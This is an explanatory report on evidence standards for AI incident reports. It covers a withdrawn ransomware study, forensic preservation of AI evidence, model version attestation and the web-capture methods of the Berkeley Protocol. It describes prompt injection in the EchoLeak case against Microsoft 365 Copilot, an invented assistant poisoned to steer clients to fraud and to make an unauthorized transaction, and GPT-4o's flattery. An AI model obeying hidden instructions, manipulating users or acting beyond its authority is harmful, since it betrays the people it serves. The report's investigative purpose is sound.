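# Evidence standards for public reports of AI misuse, manipulation and safety incidents

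## What does a public report of an AI incident claim, and what would support it?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm or to a near miss. Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from reports, such as a company's announcement that criminals used its chatbot, a research institute's description of a model that misbehaved in a test, a conversation printed in a newspaper, or a screenshot posted by a user. Usually, only the writers of these reports have the evidence. Evidence standards are rules about what the writers should keep, show and admit so that others can check their claims. Many of these rules come from older fields with the same problem: digital forensics (the examination of computers and files for use as evidence), web archiving and intelligence analysis.

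One report that failed such a check was about ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) attributed 80.83% of 2,811 recorded ransomware events to criminal groups that use AI. Two researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two people from the security company Safe Security finished the working paper in April 2025, and MIT Sloan took it down later that year.

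### How the 80% came about

Siegel and colleagues listed eight ransomware groups with a number of attacks for each: LockBit 815, RansomHub 548, Akira 314, and so on down to 74 for FunkSec, a newcomer. Each name has one footnote, apparently to show that the group uses AI. The eight numbers add up to 2,272, which is 80.83% of 2,811. Siegel and colleagues therefore counted an attack as an AI event because of who carried it out. The paper contains no test of any single attack for signs of AI.

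The total of 2,811 is also odd, because it exactly matches the sum of the 2024 column in a later table that covers only ten groups, the same eight plus Play and Medusa. The "total recorded ransomware events" were most likely just the attacks by these ten groups, in which case the percentage doesn't apply to ransomware in general. The table's heading also calls all ten groups AI-associated, and on that basis the share should have been 100%.

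The footnotes provide little better support. The one for LockBit links to *Understanding Ransomware Threat Actors* (2023), an advisory by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its US and foreign partners. It lists about forty tools that LockBit attackers used, none of them AI tools, and mentions AI only once, in general advice about phishing emails. It was published in June 2023, so it could not have documented attacks in 2024. LockBit also rents its software to many unconnected affiliates, and CISA warned that their methods vary significantly. Even good proof that one affiliate used AI would not show that AI was used in the rest of the 815 attacks. The footnote for Akira links to a web page whose title is a forecast, describing the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025".

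Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025) is a better source on the FunkSec group, and it contradicts Siegel and colleagues' figures. The security company dated the group's emergence to late 2024 and counted more than 85 claimed victims in December of that year. Siegel and colleagues attributed 34 events to FunkSec in 2023, before the group had appeared, and 74 in all of 2024.

The paper's summary and outside coverage worded the claim more strongly than the body of the paper did. The body attributes the events to "threat actors utilizing AI". In the summary at the front, AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". An MIT Sloan blog post was titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, described attacks "powered by artificial intelligence"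 and criminals deploying AI systems that run whole campaigns by themselves.

Two security researchers made the most damaging criticisms. Kevin Beaumont, quoted in TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), called the findings "almost complete nonsense" and objected that the paper gave no evidence for describing almost every major group as using AI. Marcus Hutchins criticized the method, writing that the paper seemed to count a group as using AI if it was known to use AI for anything at all, and never explained how even this was known. Some of the groups had stopped operating before 2023, one of them before the first GPT model existed.

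Both men also said that they track many of these groups and that the groups did not use AI. Readers cannot check this either. It is also hard to know whether a group used AI, because a criminal who asks a chatbot to polish an email may leave no trace of that in the victim's network. But the criticism of the method is valid even without these claims.

MIT Sloan replaced the paper with a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". According to TechRadar, Siegel told reporters that the main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare. This is a much weaker position than the paper's, and the second point suggests that attempts to measure AI use had not yet succeeded. Techzine, a technology news site, reported that the blog post was given a more neutral title, and that critics saw a possible conflict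 of interest because two MIT professors sit on the board of Safe Security, which funds the collaboration.

MIT has been more direct about a different paper. In *Assuring an accurate research record*, it declared "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", so readers know not to rely on that paper's numbers. The phrase "being updated" leaves unclear whether the ransomware paper's 80.83% figure was wrong, unproven or out of date. Anyone can still check the arithmetic, because the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, holds a copy of the ransomware paper.

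### Five claims

"AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks" runs several claims together. Taken apart, a report of an AI incident can make five:

1. An event happened.
2. An AI system was involved in it.
3. The AI system made a difference to it.
4. A named party was responsible for it.
5. The AI system acted for a stated reason.

Some of these claims depend on others. An AI system must have been involved in an attack to have made a difference to it or to have acted in it for a reason. But evidence that AI was involved doesn't show that it made a difference, since a criminal may use a chatbot in an attack that would have gone the same way without one. Responsibility is a separate claim, because investigators can be certain that LockBit carried out an attack without knowing whether anybody used AI. Siegel and colleagues took evidence about who was responsible as evidence that AI was involved, and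 then wrote as though the AI had made the difference.

Even the claim that an event happened can be hard to verify. Ransomware groups publish the names of alleged victims on leak sites, and many counts of attacks start from those lists, but the groups use the sites to advertise themselves. France's cybersecurity agency handled 80 alerts linked to LockBit between July 2020 and the CISA advisory of June 2023. In about 13% of them, it could neither confirm nor deny a breach because the alert came from the attackers' own online claims. The date on a leak site may also fall months after the attack. Check Point Research found that the ransomware group FunkSec had recycled many of its "leaked" datasets from older campaigns, and The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that the listed companies it described had not publicly confirmed any attack. Better evidence would be the encrypted files themselves,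 records from the victim's network, or a statement by the victim.

Evidence that AI was involved has to come from elsewhere, either the tools or whoever ran them. The ransomware group FunkSec shows what evidence a careful outsider can get. Its scripts contained long comments in perfect English, while its members wrote very basic English everywhere else. The group also linked its ransomware to AI assistance and released a chatbot for malicious use. Check Point Research concluded from this that the development was "likely" AI-assisted. That wording seems about right, because fluent comments can come from copied code and criminals may exaggerate what they have done. Records of the sessions in which a model wrote the code would settle whether AI was used, but normally only the company that runs the model has them.

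Whether the AI made a difference depends on what would have happened without it. Check Point Research suggested that AI may have helped an apparently unskilled author to release new versions only days apart. A stronger claim would require knowing how fast the same author worked before, or how fast similar authors work without AI. Beaumont made this kind of argument in a passage reproduced in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, pointing out that the companies that clean up after attacks keep finding that attackers got in the same ways, through stolen passwords and unpatched devices. This is evidence against AI being how attackers get in, but it is less informative about what they do once inside.

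A claim about who is responsible needs evidence that ties a person or group to the act. Check Point Research placed FunkSec's developer in Algeria based on where the files came from, a ransom note naming a group called Ghost Algeria, and a screenshot that a member had carelessly posted. But the same member's YouTube profile gave Russia as the location, and a shared link pointed to Brazil. Such clues are easy to fake, so investigators look for several that agree and that they were not meant to find. Attribution has its own conventions for stating confidence, particularly when an AI company accuses its own users.

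The hardest claim to support is that an AI system acted for a particular reason. Siegel and colleagues wrote that LockBit 3.0 uses AI models to pick the best moment for encryption, often nights, weekends or holidays. A human attacker would pick the same times, so the timing does not show whether a model chose it. Even if a model did, it might have been following an instruction. A report that gives a system's reason needs at least the system's instructions and a record of what it did, and preferably a test of whether it behaves differently once the supposed reason is removed.

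### Incidents, near harms, misuse and manipulation

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that started in 2020, draws mostly on press reports. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, defined an incident as "An alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". Because the harm need only be "alleged", an event can enter the database before anyone has established it. A near harm is one that almost happened, such as a transfer to a fraudster that a bank clerk stops in time. A risk alone does not count as an incident. The editors had at least nine reports of facial recognition at checkpoints for Palestinians, but McGregor and colleagues explained that these had not become an incident because nobody yet knew of a person whom the system had misidentified. They proposed the label "issue" for such cases.

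Other collections, and laws that require reporting, define incidents differently. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) names three commonly cited repositories, each with its own definition. Counts depend on these definitions. The incident index in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds together harms that occurred, attempts at misuse that companies blocked, and harms alleged in lawsuits, without separating near misses from actual harms. The paper describes the index as a very noisy signal for this reason. A rise in such a number could mean more harm, better blocking, or more lawsuits.

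Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause or assist harm, so a report of misuse always includes a claim about somebody's intention. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them reasons. An incident can involve both. FunkSec introduced itself in October 2024 with a video of a supposedly leaked call between Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu, which Check Point Research judged to be clearly AI-generated. Making the recording was misuse of an AI system, and it was also an attempt to manipulate listeners. But a chatbot that flatters a lonely user into staying online may manipulate without anyone having planned it, in which case there is no misuse to report.

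In *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of incidents from the news, 18.16% of incidents fell under cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, and 11.75% under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Such labels are only as reliable as the evidence for them. Unlike the ransomware paper, *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, includes worked examples that show each label with the words in the incident record or news article on which it is based. Readers who doubt a label can check those words, though the article itself may be wrong.

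### What there is to keep

A *prompt* is the text that someone gives a model to respond to. A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the operator of a service puts before the user's text, normally out of the user's sight. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) includes a real example of each. The system prompt addressed the model as a distinguished expert in AI and defined "incident" and "risk", and the user prompt supplied sentences describing a risk. Someone who saw only the user prompt would have a poor idea of why the model answered as it did.

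The *context window* is the amount of text a model can process at once, including the system prompt, the conversation so far and any documents. Text outside the window has no direct effect on the next answer, which is one reason a model may fail to use something the user said at the start of a long conversation. An *agent* is a model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can search the web, edit files or send messages, then continue based on the result. Agents make evidence harder to collect because the traces of their actions are spread across other people's systems.

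A *log* is an automatic record of events with their times, such as an account connecting at 14:02 and a file changing at 14:03. A *transcript* is the full record of a model's inputs, outputs and actions in one session, so a screenshot of a chat shows only part of it. The transcript includes the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. The user may see only a summary of this text or none of it, and the text may not give the real cause of the action. The *model version* is the exact model that ran. A company can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, so the name and a rough date may not be enough to identify the model a user was talking to.

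### Hashes and custody

Suppose a man saves a chatbot conversation that he believes talked him into sending money to a stranger. He wants to give the file to a reporter and be able to show later that nobody altered it, so he computes the file's hash. A hash is a short code that a program derives from a file, and in practice it changes if any part of the file changes. With the common method SHA-256, "hello" gives a code beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3. No one has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 code.

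Everyone who handles the file then adds a line to a record called the chain of custody, which shows who held the evidence, when, and what they did to it. In this invented case, it might look like this:

| When | Who | What they did | Hash begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 21:10 | The user | Exported the conversation | 7be1 |
| 4 March, 09:30 | The reporter | Received a copy by email | 7be1 |
| 6 March, 11:00 | An outside expert | Received a copy on a drive | 7be1 |
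| 6 March, 15:45 | The expert | Made a second copy without the names | c240 |

The codes match through the third line, so the expert received exactly the file that the user hashed on 3 March. The last code differs because the second copy was redacted, which is recorded in the last line. Without that line, someone who found the second copy could not tell an honest redaction from tampering.

But the match proves only that the file is unchanged since the hash was computed. If the man rewrote the chatbot's answers at 21:05 and computed the hash five minutes later, every line of the table would look the same, so the hash is no evidence that the content is true. It also doesn't show who made the file or when, and the times in the table come from the people who wrote them down. To establish a date that doesn't depend on his word, the man would need a record outside his control, such as a log at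 the chatbot company. If he had published the hash somewhere with a reliable date, he could at least show that the file existed by then.

The same limits apply to professionals. Check Point Research ended its FunkSec report with nine hashes, which an investigator can use to confirm that a file is one of those listed. The claims that an Algerian wrote the file and had help from a language model depend on the report's other evidence.

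Readers can hold a public report to three standards. The first, preservation, means that the writers keep the original material unaltered, with a record of who handled it. Siegel and colleagues printed totals for each group but no list of the events behind them. The second, reproducibility, means that other people can repeat the work and check whether they get the same result. Anyone can divide 2,272 by 2,811, but nobody outside the team can repeat the step that classified LockBit's attacks as AI attacks. The third is separating observed findings, which the preserved evidence shows directly, from inferred findings, which go beyond that evidence and depend on stated assumptions. The paper combined the two in a single percentage, since LockBit's 815 events in 2024 were at best observed, while the claim that AI drove them was inferred.

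## What must be saved from an AI system after an incident, and in what order?

Preservation comes before the other two standards because nobody can repeat a test on evidence that has disappeared. Some evidence from an AI system disappears within seconds, and much of the rest belongs to a company other than the one that first notices the harm. Digital forensics has dealt with short-lived evidence for decades, so its rules are a sensible place to start.

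### The rules for ordinary computers

*Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) advises system administrators to collect evidence in "order of volatility", starting with whatever will disappear soonest. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, published the document as current best practice. On a typical computer, the order is the processor's registers and cache, then memory and the list of running programs, temporary files, the disk, logs on other machines, the physical and network layout, and finally archives.

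Several of their other rules come from the same worry. Investigators should finish collecting evidence before they analyze any of it. They should leave the machine running until they have collected everything, because a shutdown empties the memory and an attacker may have changed the shutdown scripts to destroy evidence. They should make a bit-for-bit copy of the disk and analyze a second copy, since analysis will almost certainly change the record of when each file was last opened. They should note how far the computer's clock is from standard time, so that others can line up its logs with those of other machines.

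The *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2006, divides an investigation into collection, examination, analysis and reporting. It advises investigators to decide what to collect first by weighing each source's likely value, its volatility and the effort of getting it. Getting records from an internet provider, for example, typically requires a court order. If an event has two plausible explanations, the guide says the report should consider both, and the analyst should try to prove or disprove each.

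The international standard on the subject is ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012). It distinguishes between a repeatable process, which gives the same results on the same computer and hard drive, and a reproducible one, which gives the same results on different equipment with a different operator. It does not cover the analysis of evidence or preparations made before an incident. BSI, the British standards body, still lists the 2012 text as current, though under review.

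These texts predate today's AI systems. ISO/IEC's list of devices, which it calls indicative, includes hard drives, mobile phones, satellite navigation and CCTV cameras, and NIST's table of storage media begins with the floppy disk. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) names kinds of evidence that the older texts do not describe in detail, including a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), its training data, the prompts, the documents a system retrieved to help it answer, and the records of its tool calls.

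The old rules for files and network traffic largely cover the weights, since an investigator who has them can hash them like any other file. But most investigators don't have them. An investigator with a copy of a disk can examine it again years later, while someone who reaches a model only over the internet depends on a company that may replace it at any time. Even an unchanged model can answer the same prompt differently, because the software usually chooses each word with some randomness. Dehghantanha and Homayoun concluded that the older standards need extensions for AI, but did not propose replacing them.

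### Nine layers of evidence

Their main extension is an order of volatility for AI systems, modeled on Brezinski and Killalea's. The table lists evidence from shortest-lived to longest-lived.

| Layer | What it contains | How it disappears | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accelerator memory | The model's intermediate calculations, on a graphics processor or similar chip | New calculations overwrite it, sometimes within one request | Whoever runs the chips, usually only with recording tools already in place |
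| 2. Assembled context window | The complete text that the model received, including the system prompt and retrieved documents | It goes when the request ends, unless software saves it | Whoever runs the software that passes requests to the model |
| 3. Traffic in transit | Requests, responses and tool calls on their way between machines | It passes once | Anyone who was already capturing traffic at that point |
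| 4. Host memory | The working state of the serving program or agent software | A restart clears it | Whoever runs the machine, though tools for interpreting it are immature |
| 5. Serving logs | Requests, responses and decisions about which model handled them | Nobody switched logging on, or the retention period ends | The provider and the deploying firm, each for its own systems |
| 6. Retrieval store | The documents that the system searches when it answers | People add, remove or re-index documents | Usually the deploying firm |
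| 7. Agent traces and memory | Saved tool calls, and notes that the agent has built up | The software never saves them, or later deletes or changes them | Whoever runs the agent |
| 8. Weights and checkpoints | The trained model and versions saved during training | The provider deletes them, which is uncommon in the short term | The provider, or anyone if the weights are public |
| 9. Training data and lineage | The data and the process that produced the model | Slowly, if at all | Usually only the original developer |

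An investigator who arrives the next morning will usually find nothing from the top three layers unless someone set up recording beforehand. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe recovering accelerator memory with current tools as "largely aspirational".

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined what evidence the AI agent OpenClaw leaves behind. OpenClaw is a popular open-source assistant that runs on the user's own machine and can send emails, control a browser and execute commands. They installed it on a virtual computer, carried out one action at a time, and copied the disk after each action. They then compared each copy with the one before to see which files had changed. The richest evidence was the session transcript, which pairs every tool call with its result. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript file.

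OpenClaw does not save the assembled context window. An investigator has to approximate it from old configuration files, the agent's memory files and any edits that appear in the transcript. The transcript does not record changes the user made to a memory file by hand. How much of the model's reasoning survives depends on the model's provider. For models such as Claude and Gemini, OpenClaw receives only summaries of the reasoning, so the full text never reaches the user's disk.

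When it starts, OpenClaw also deletes any runtime logs more than 24 hours old. A user who restarts a misbehaving assistant two days after an incident may therefore erase the log of it, a risk similar to the one Brezinski and Killalea warned about when shutting down a computer. The log records tool calls separately from the transcript, so a call that appears only in the log suggests that somebody tampered with the transcript.

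Investigators should not follow the nine layers mechanically. OpenClaw, for example, keeps a register of the tasks it delegates to helper agents, and depending on the settings, an entry may disappear immediately or about an hour after its creation. The register belongs with the agent traces in layer 7, yet its entries can disappear well before the logs in layer 5. Brezinski and Killalea's advice to establish the order for each system still holds, and investigators should give that system's deletion times more weight than the general list.

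Dehghantanha and Homayoun would collect the most volatile evidence within reach first, however informative the durable evidence might be. NIST also weighs value and effort, which seems better when time is short. An investigator who considers only volatility could spend a day trying to interpret a server's memory with immature tools while a readable log expires.

### One incident, three investigations

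Access strongly affects what an investigator can conclude, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun divide it into three levels. White-box access, which the provider normally has, covers the model's weights, its training data and the process that produced the model. Grey-box access covers the material around the model, such as logs, prompts, the retrieval store and tool-call records. A business that uses another company's model typically has this level of access, which they consider the most common. Black-box access is limited to inputs, outputs and other behavior visible from outside. Real cases are often mixed, since an investigator may have the logs without the system prompt, or the weights without the training data.

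They illustrate the levels with an invented case. A financial advice firm gives its clients an assistant built on another company's model. The assistant has a system prompt, a retrieval store, the clients' past interactions, and a transaction tool guarded by policy checks. Over several weeks it steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it makes a transaction that nobody authorized. Possible causes are bad examples planted in the data used for fine-tuning (extra training for a particular purpose), a corrupted document in the retrieval store, hidden instructions in something the assistant read, an update to the model, and a weakness in the checks on the transaction tool.

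The provider has white-box access. It saves and signs the weights and the fine-tuning data, then applies training data attribution, which estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a behavior. The attribution links the steering to poisoned examples, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade this finding as high confidence.

The firm has grey-box access. It freezes its retrieval store and exports its records with hashes and timestamps. It finds, with medium confidence, that the entry in the store does not reproduce the steering by itself and that the policy checks ran as configured.

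The regulator has only transcripts and the version names that others reported to it, and it later learns that the provider has already updated the model. It builds a surrogate, a model that imitates the original, and uses the surrogate to show that the harmful behavior was systematic. It cannot tell whether the original model or its inputs caused the behavior, so it has low confidence in its conclusion.

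These grades are part of the story, so they illustrate the argument but don't test it, and each can be questioned. Dehghantanha and Homayoun caution that white-box methods give indications rather than automatic proof, and that their results in large models are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. The provider also has an interest in the outcome. A finding that its own fine-tuning data was poisoned is more believable than a finding that the firm's documents were to blame, because it goes against that interest.

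The firm's failure to reproduce the steering would be weak evidence about the document if the provider had updated the model before the test, because the update might have caused the failure. A policy check can also run exactly as configured and still be too weak.

A well-preserved transcript can establish that the assistant recommended the product, even if the model later changes. The low-confidence grade in the regulator's case therefore seems too pessimistic for the externally observed behavior, since it was given because the model had changed. After the update, though, the regulator could no longer test why the assistant made the recommendation.

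### Why the best evidence is often out of reach

The short-lived evidence at the top of the nine layers is closest to the event, but it survives only if someone had already arranged to record it. The long-lived evidence at the bottom is often the most informative about poisoned data or a model's origins, but the provider usually holds it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this tension the volatility-reachability inversion. A client who lost money through the assistant has at best a copy of the conversation, and how she captured it will affect whether others can rely on it. She can ask the firm for its logs, but the firm doesn't have the weights, and there is no standard procedure for getting evidence from a provider.

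The inversion doesn't always hold. If an instruction hidden in an email caused the incident, the victim's own mailbox may contain the best clue. When evidence is out of reach, NIST advises looking for other sources of the same information, and some exist for AI systems. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) lists the evidence that an AI system produces from its planning to its use. It points out that outside companies may still hold data about users' behavior after one party has deleted it, and that public reviews can show how a system's behavior seemed to change over time. Audits and test results may also confirm the system's state on a given date.

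Staeves and colleagues also warned that many traces have no established method of analysis, so obtaining the evidence may not be enough. It is also not yet clear which procedure works best. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe their process model as a first scaffold and state that nobody has evaluated it on a body of real investigations. Staeves and colleagues applied theirs to one real investigation, and Gruber and Hilgert worked with a single agent in a laboratory. The order of volatility is a reasonable checklist, but nobody has yet measured how much evidence it saves.

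### What developers should keep and reports should contain

A developer can avoid much of this trouble by deciding in advance what to keep. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) identifies the information needed to test each possible cause of an incident. It groups the causes into system factors (such as training data or a badly written system prompt), contextual factors (such as a malicious web page or a broken tool) and cognitive errors (such as overlooking an important input). The term "cognitive errors" describes observable mistakes and does not assume that an agent thinks as a person does.

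The most important item for Ezell and colleagues is the activity log, a record of everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it. Suppose an investigator suspects a prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. If the complete log contains no such instructions, the explanation fails. If it contains them and the agent's next actions follow them, the explanation becomes much stronger. Separate logs for each component also help investigators distinguish a filter's failure to catch the instructions from the model's compliance with them. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store complete logs by default, with timestamps and anonymized identifiers for users and sessions. The incident report could include a redacted version.

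They applied this to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to users' emails and documents. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user, and Microsoft fixed the problem after they reported it. The public advisories describe what happened but don't give the details that would explain why. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden commands for trusted requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To determine which happened, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning text, though the last is imperfect evidence. They would also need documentation of Copilot's defenses and the patch to judge whether the fix was adequate.

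A report should also give the exact version of the model and of the system around it, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Investigators need these to rerun the system under the same conditions. They can also use the version to group incidents. If many users report the same behavior from one version and none report it from the previous version, the cause is probably the system rather than one user's unusual prompt.

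Developers should keep change logs to test whether an update introduced the problem. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the behavior in combination. Testing this explanation requires a list of the changes. The list must cover more than training. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company attributed this to a modification of the system prompt, which a log of weight changes alone would not have recorded.

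The remaining items concern tools. A report should name each tool and its version, the actions it allows and the access it requires. These details help show whether an agent had more power than its task needed, as may be the case when an agent with access to a user's whole computer damages it. Developers should also keep a record of each interaction with a tool, including any errors and the tool's state before and after. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer service agent that normally looks up a customer's past orders, but gives generic advice when a limit on the number of requests blocks the lookup. This might look like a fault in the model if only the conversation were saved, but an error code in the tool's records would show that the request limit was the cause.

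### Proving which model ran

Anyone who reruns the system after an incident needs to know that it is still the same system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun identify *model version attestation* as a missing capability. They mean a verifiable, time-stamped link between an observed behavior and the model version, configuration, retrieval state and serving conditions that produced it.

A customer usually gets a version string, which is a name and perhaps a date that the provider reports with each answer. This is weaker evidence because the provider can change the system without changing the label, and the label may not cover the system prompt or the retrieval store.

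Such changes do occur. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints, the internet addresses at which companies offer models to other software. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each one a minimal prompt and asked for a single token, which is a word or part of a word. These endpoints also return the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens, which vary slightly even when nothing has changed. Chauvin and colleagues therefore compared averages from two sets of samples:

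S = (1/n) × Σ |average log probability of token i in set 1 − average in set 2|

Here n is the number of different tokens that appeared. To judge whether S is large enough to matter, the test pools the samples, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a difference at least as large as S. If this rarely happens, something has probably changed. For example, the monitoring detected nine likely changes across 14 endpoints at the provider Fireworks and 11 across 71 at Chutes.

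The test cannot identify what changed. New weights, a new system prompt and new hardware can all shift the probabilities, so a detected change does not show that a provider secretly replaced a model. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, return log probabilities. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security methods, customers of a closed model can only compare its present answers with samples they took earlier. Most people harmed by an AI system will not have taken any samples. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites a finding by Cai and colleagues that tests of outputs are unreliable when a provider makes a subtle substitution.

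Stronger proof requires the provider's help when the answer is generated. *From Models to Services* describes TOPLOC, in which the provider commits to a kind of hash of the model's intermediate calculations. A verifier can later detect whether the model, the prompt or the numerical precision was different, while tolerating normal small variations. zkLLM produces a mathematical proof that the computation was correct, but a single proof can take up to about 15 minutes for models of up to 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. *AEX* (2026) proposes a simpler method, a digital signature that ties a request to its response. The signature would expose a doctored conversation, but by itself it wouldn't prove which weights produced the answer.

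None of these methods provides everything in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's definition, which includes the state of the retrieval store. Attestation would also be of limited use if the provider had deleted the old model, because investigators could prove which version ran but couldn't test it. A provider that wants others to be able to investigate incidents must therefore keep its retired versions as well as their names.

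### Privacy and cost

One drawback of fuller logging is the risk to users' privacy. Conversations with AI systems can include medical questions, business secrets and private quarrels, and stored conversations can leak. The older standards recognized this risk. NIST noted that recording a user's keystrokes yields a valuable record but can violate privacy unless users know about it. Brezinski and Killalea told investigators not to intrude on people's privacy without strong justification.

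In European law, the AI Act requires some logging, but data protection law limits it. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's duties into practical checks. For record-keeping, it lists logs, version control and a full history of models and datasets, along with deletion policies that keep only the necessary records.

Ezell and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, that developers store complete logs for a limited period and extend it if an investigation begins. They cite Anthropic, which in 2025 stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. Developers could also keep logs for longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, for example when an agent helps with financial decisions. Longer storage would be needed in the invented case of the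 financial assistant, because the steering went on for several weeks and a 30-day limit could erase the first conversations before anyone noticed a pattern. Some business customers also have agreements under which the provider stores nothing, which may make a thorough investigation impossible.

The conflict is much less severe for version numbers, change logs, configuration settings and tool versions, which take up little space and contain little or no personal data. Companies may have commercial reasons to keep these records confidential, but they have no good privacy reason to delete them after a month. Privacy concerns and storage costs are greatest for complete transcripts, so it is easier to defend keeping those for a limited period, with deletion promptly suspended after a complaint. Signatures like those *AEX* proposes could reduce the conflict further, because a customer who keeps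 a signed conversation could show that it is genuine even after the provider has deleted its copy.

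## How can web pages, posts and chatbot conversations be captured so that others can check them?

An investigator outside the AI company can see only what a browser shows, which can change within minutes. The company may delete a chatbot's public reply, or a user may take down a post once reporters start calling. The investigator therefore needs a copy that will convince people who never saw the original.

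People usually capture a page or conversation with a screenshot, which is poor evidence. Desktop browsers include tools for editing a page's text on screen, so anyone can change a chatbot's reply and then take a screenshot. Saving the page as a file is only slightly better. The file contains text and links as well as a picture, but it may also include the edited words, and it leaves out most of what passed between the browser and the server.

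### What a web archive records

When someone opens a page, the browser sends the server a request with the page's address and some details about the browser. The server responds with a status code (200 for success, 404 for a missing page), headers such as the date and content type, and the content itself. The first response is usually HTML, the code that sets out the page. The HTML refers to images, scripts and data, which the browser requests separately, so one page can take dozens of exchanges.

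Web archiving software saves the requests sent to a web server and the responses it returns. In WARC, the standard file format, each request and each response can have its own record with an address, a time and usually a hash. *Announcing WACZ Format 1.0* (Kreymer and Dickson, 2021) introduced a newer format from the archiving project Webrecorder. A WACZ file is a ZIP package containing WARC files, indexes and descriptive data. The package includes a full-text index, according to the Library of Congress' *Web Archive Collection Zipped*. A reader opens the package in replay software, which loads the saved responses instead of contacting the live server.

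A capture is mainly better than a screenshot because it gives others much more to check. A capture of a chatbot's reply may include the data from which the browser built the page, often with a message number and creation time that the page doesn't display. A forger would have to change all of these consistently. Other people can also compare the scripts and headers with their own captures of the same site from the same day.

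Kreymer and Dickson also announced a browser extension that supports the format. An extension can record pages behind a login, such as private chats, which public archives can't reach. But a recorded request may contain the cookies that keep the user logged in, so publishing the raw file could give strangers access to the account.

A WARC file can still be a forgery. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) explains why encryption doesn't prevent this. The browser and the server share a secret key during a session, and the server never signs what it sends, so a user who holds the key can write a transcript that looks like a real one. TLSNotary, which develops an alternative, concludes that a session recorded alone is exactly as convincing as a screenshot. That is right about cryptographic proof but too strong about evidence in general, because a detailed forgery gives its maker more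 chances to make a mistake.

### The Berkeley Protocol

The most useful rules for this work come from human rights investigations, where the most valuable footage is often the most likely to disappear because platforms remove violent material. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* is a guide to investigating abuses using public online material. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) wrote it with the University of California, Berkeley, and published the final edition in 2022.

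The protocol accepts a screenshot for internal notes. For evidence in court, it sets a minimum of three things: the page's address, its HTML source code, and an image of the full page with the date and time. Investigators should also collect:

- images and videos embedded in the page
- hidden details such as the uploader's user number and the time of upload
- any surrounding comments needed to understand the item
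- the collector's name, the internet address of the machine, and the time from a synchronized clock
- a hash, computed at the moment of collection

The rule about source code needs some adapting for chatbots because many chatbot sites first send a nearly empty HTML page and then load the conversation as separate data. The saved source code may therefore contain none of the reply. A WARC capture made while the conversation loads includes that data.

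Before collecting anything, investigators should be able to explain why it is relevant, partly to avoid gathering private information unnecessarily. If an item is likely to disappear, they should save the most reliable version they know of and keep looking for a better one.

OHCHR distinguishes between an evidentiary copy, which nobody changes after the investigator collects it, and working copies. Investigators do all their analysis on working copies, preferably in a separate storage system, and document every change, including the making of a copy. OHCHR also relays IT experts' advice to keep at least three copies on two types of storage, with one in a different place. Storage decays, so investigators should regularly recompute the hashes of a random sample of files.

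### Dates and signatures

A trusted timestamp gives a hash a date that doesn't depend on the investigator's word. The usual method is RFC 3161, a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2001, and it works as follows:

1. The investigator computes the file's hash and sends only the hash to a timestamping authority, so the authority never sees the file.
2. The authority adds the current time and signs the hash and the time together.
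3. The investigator keeps the signed result, called a token, with the file.
4. A reader recomputes the hash, compares it with the one in the token, and checks the authority's signature.

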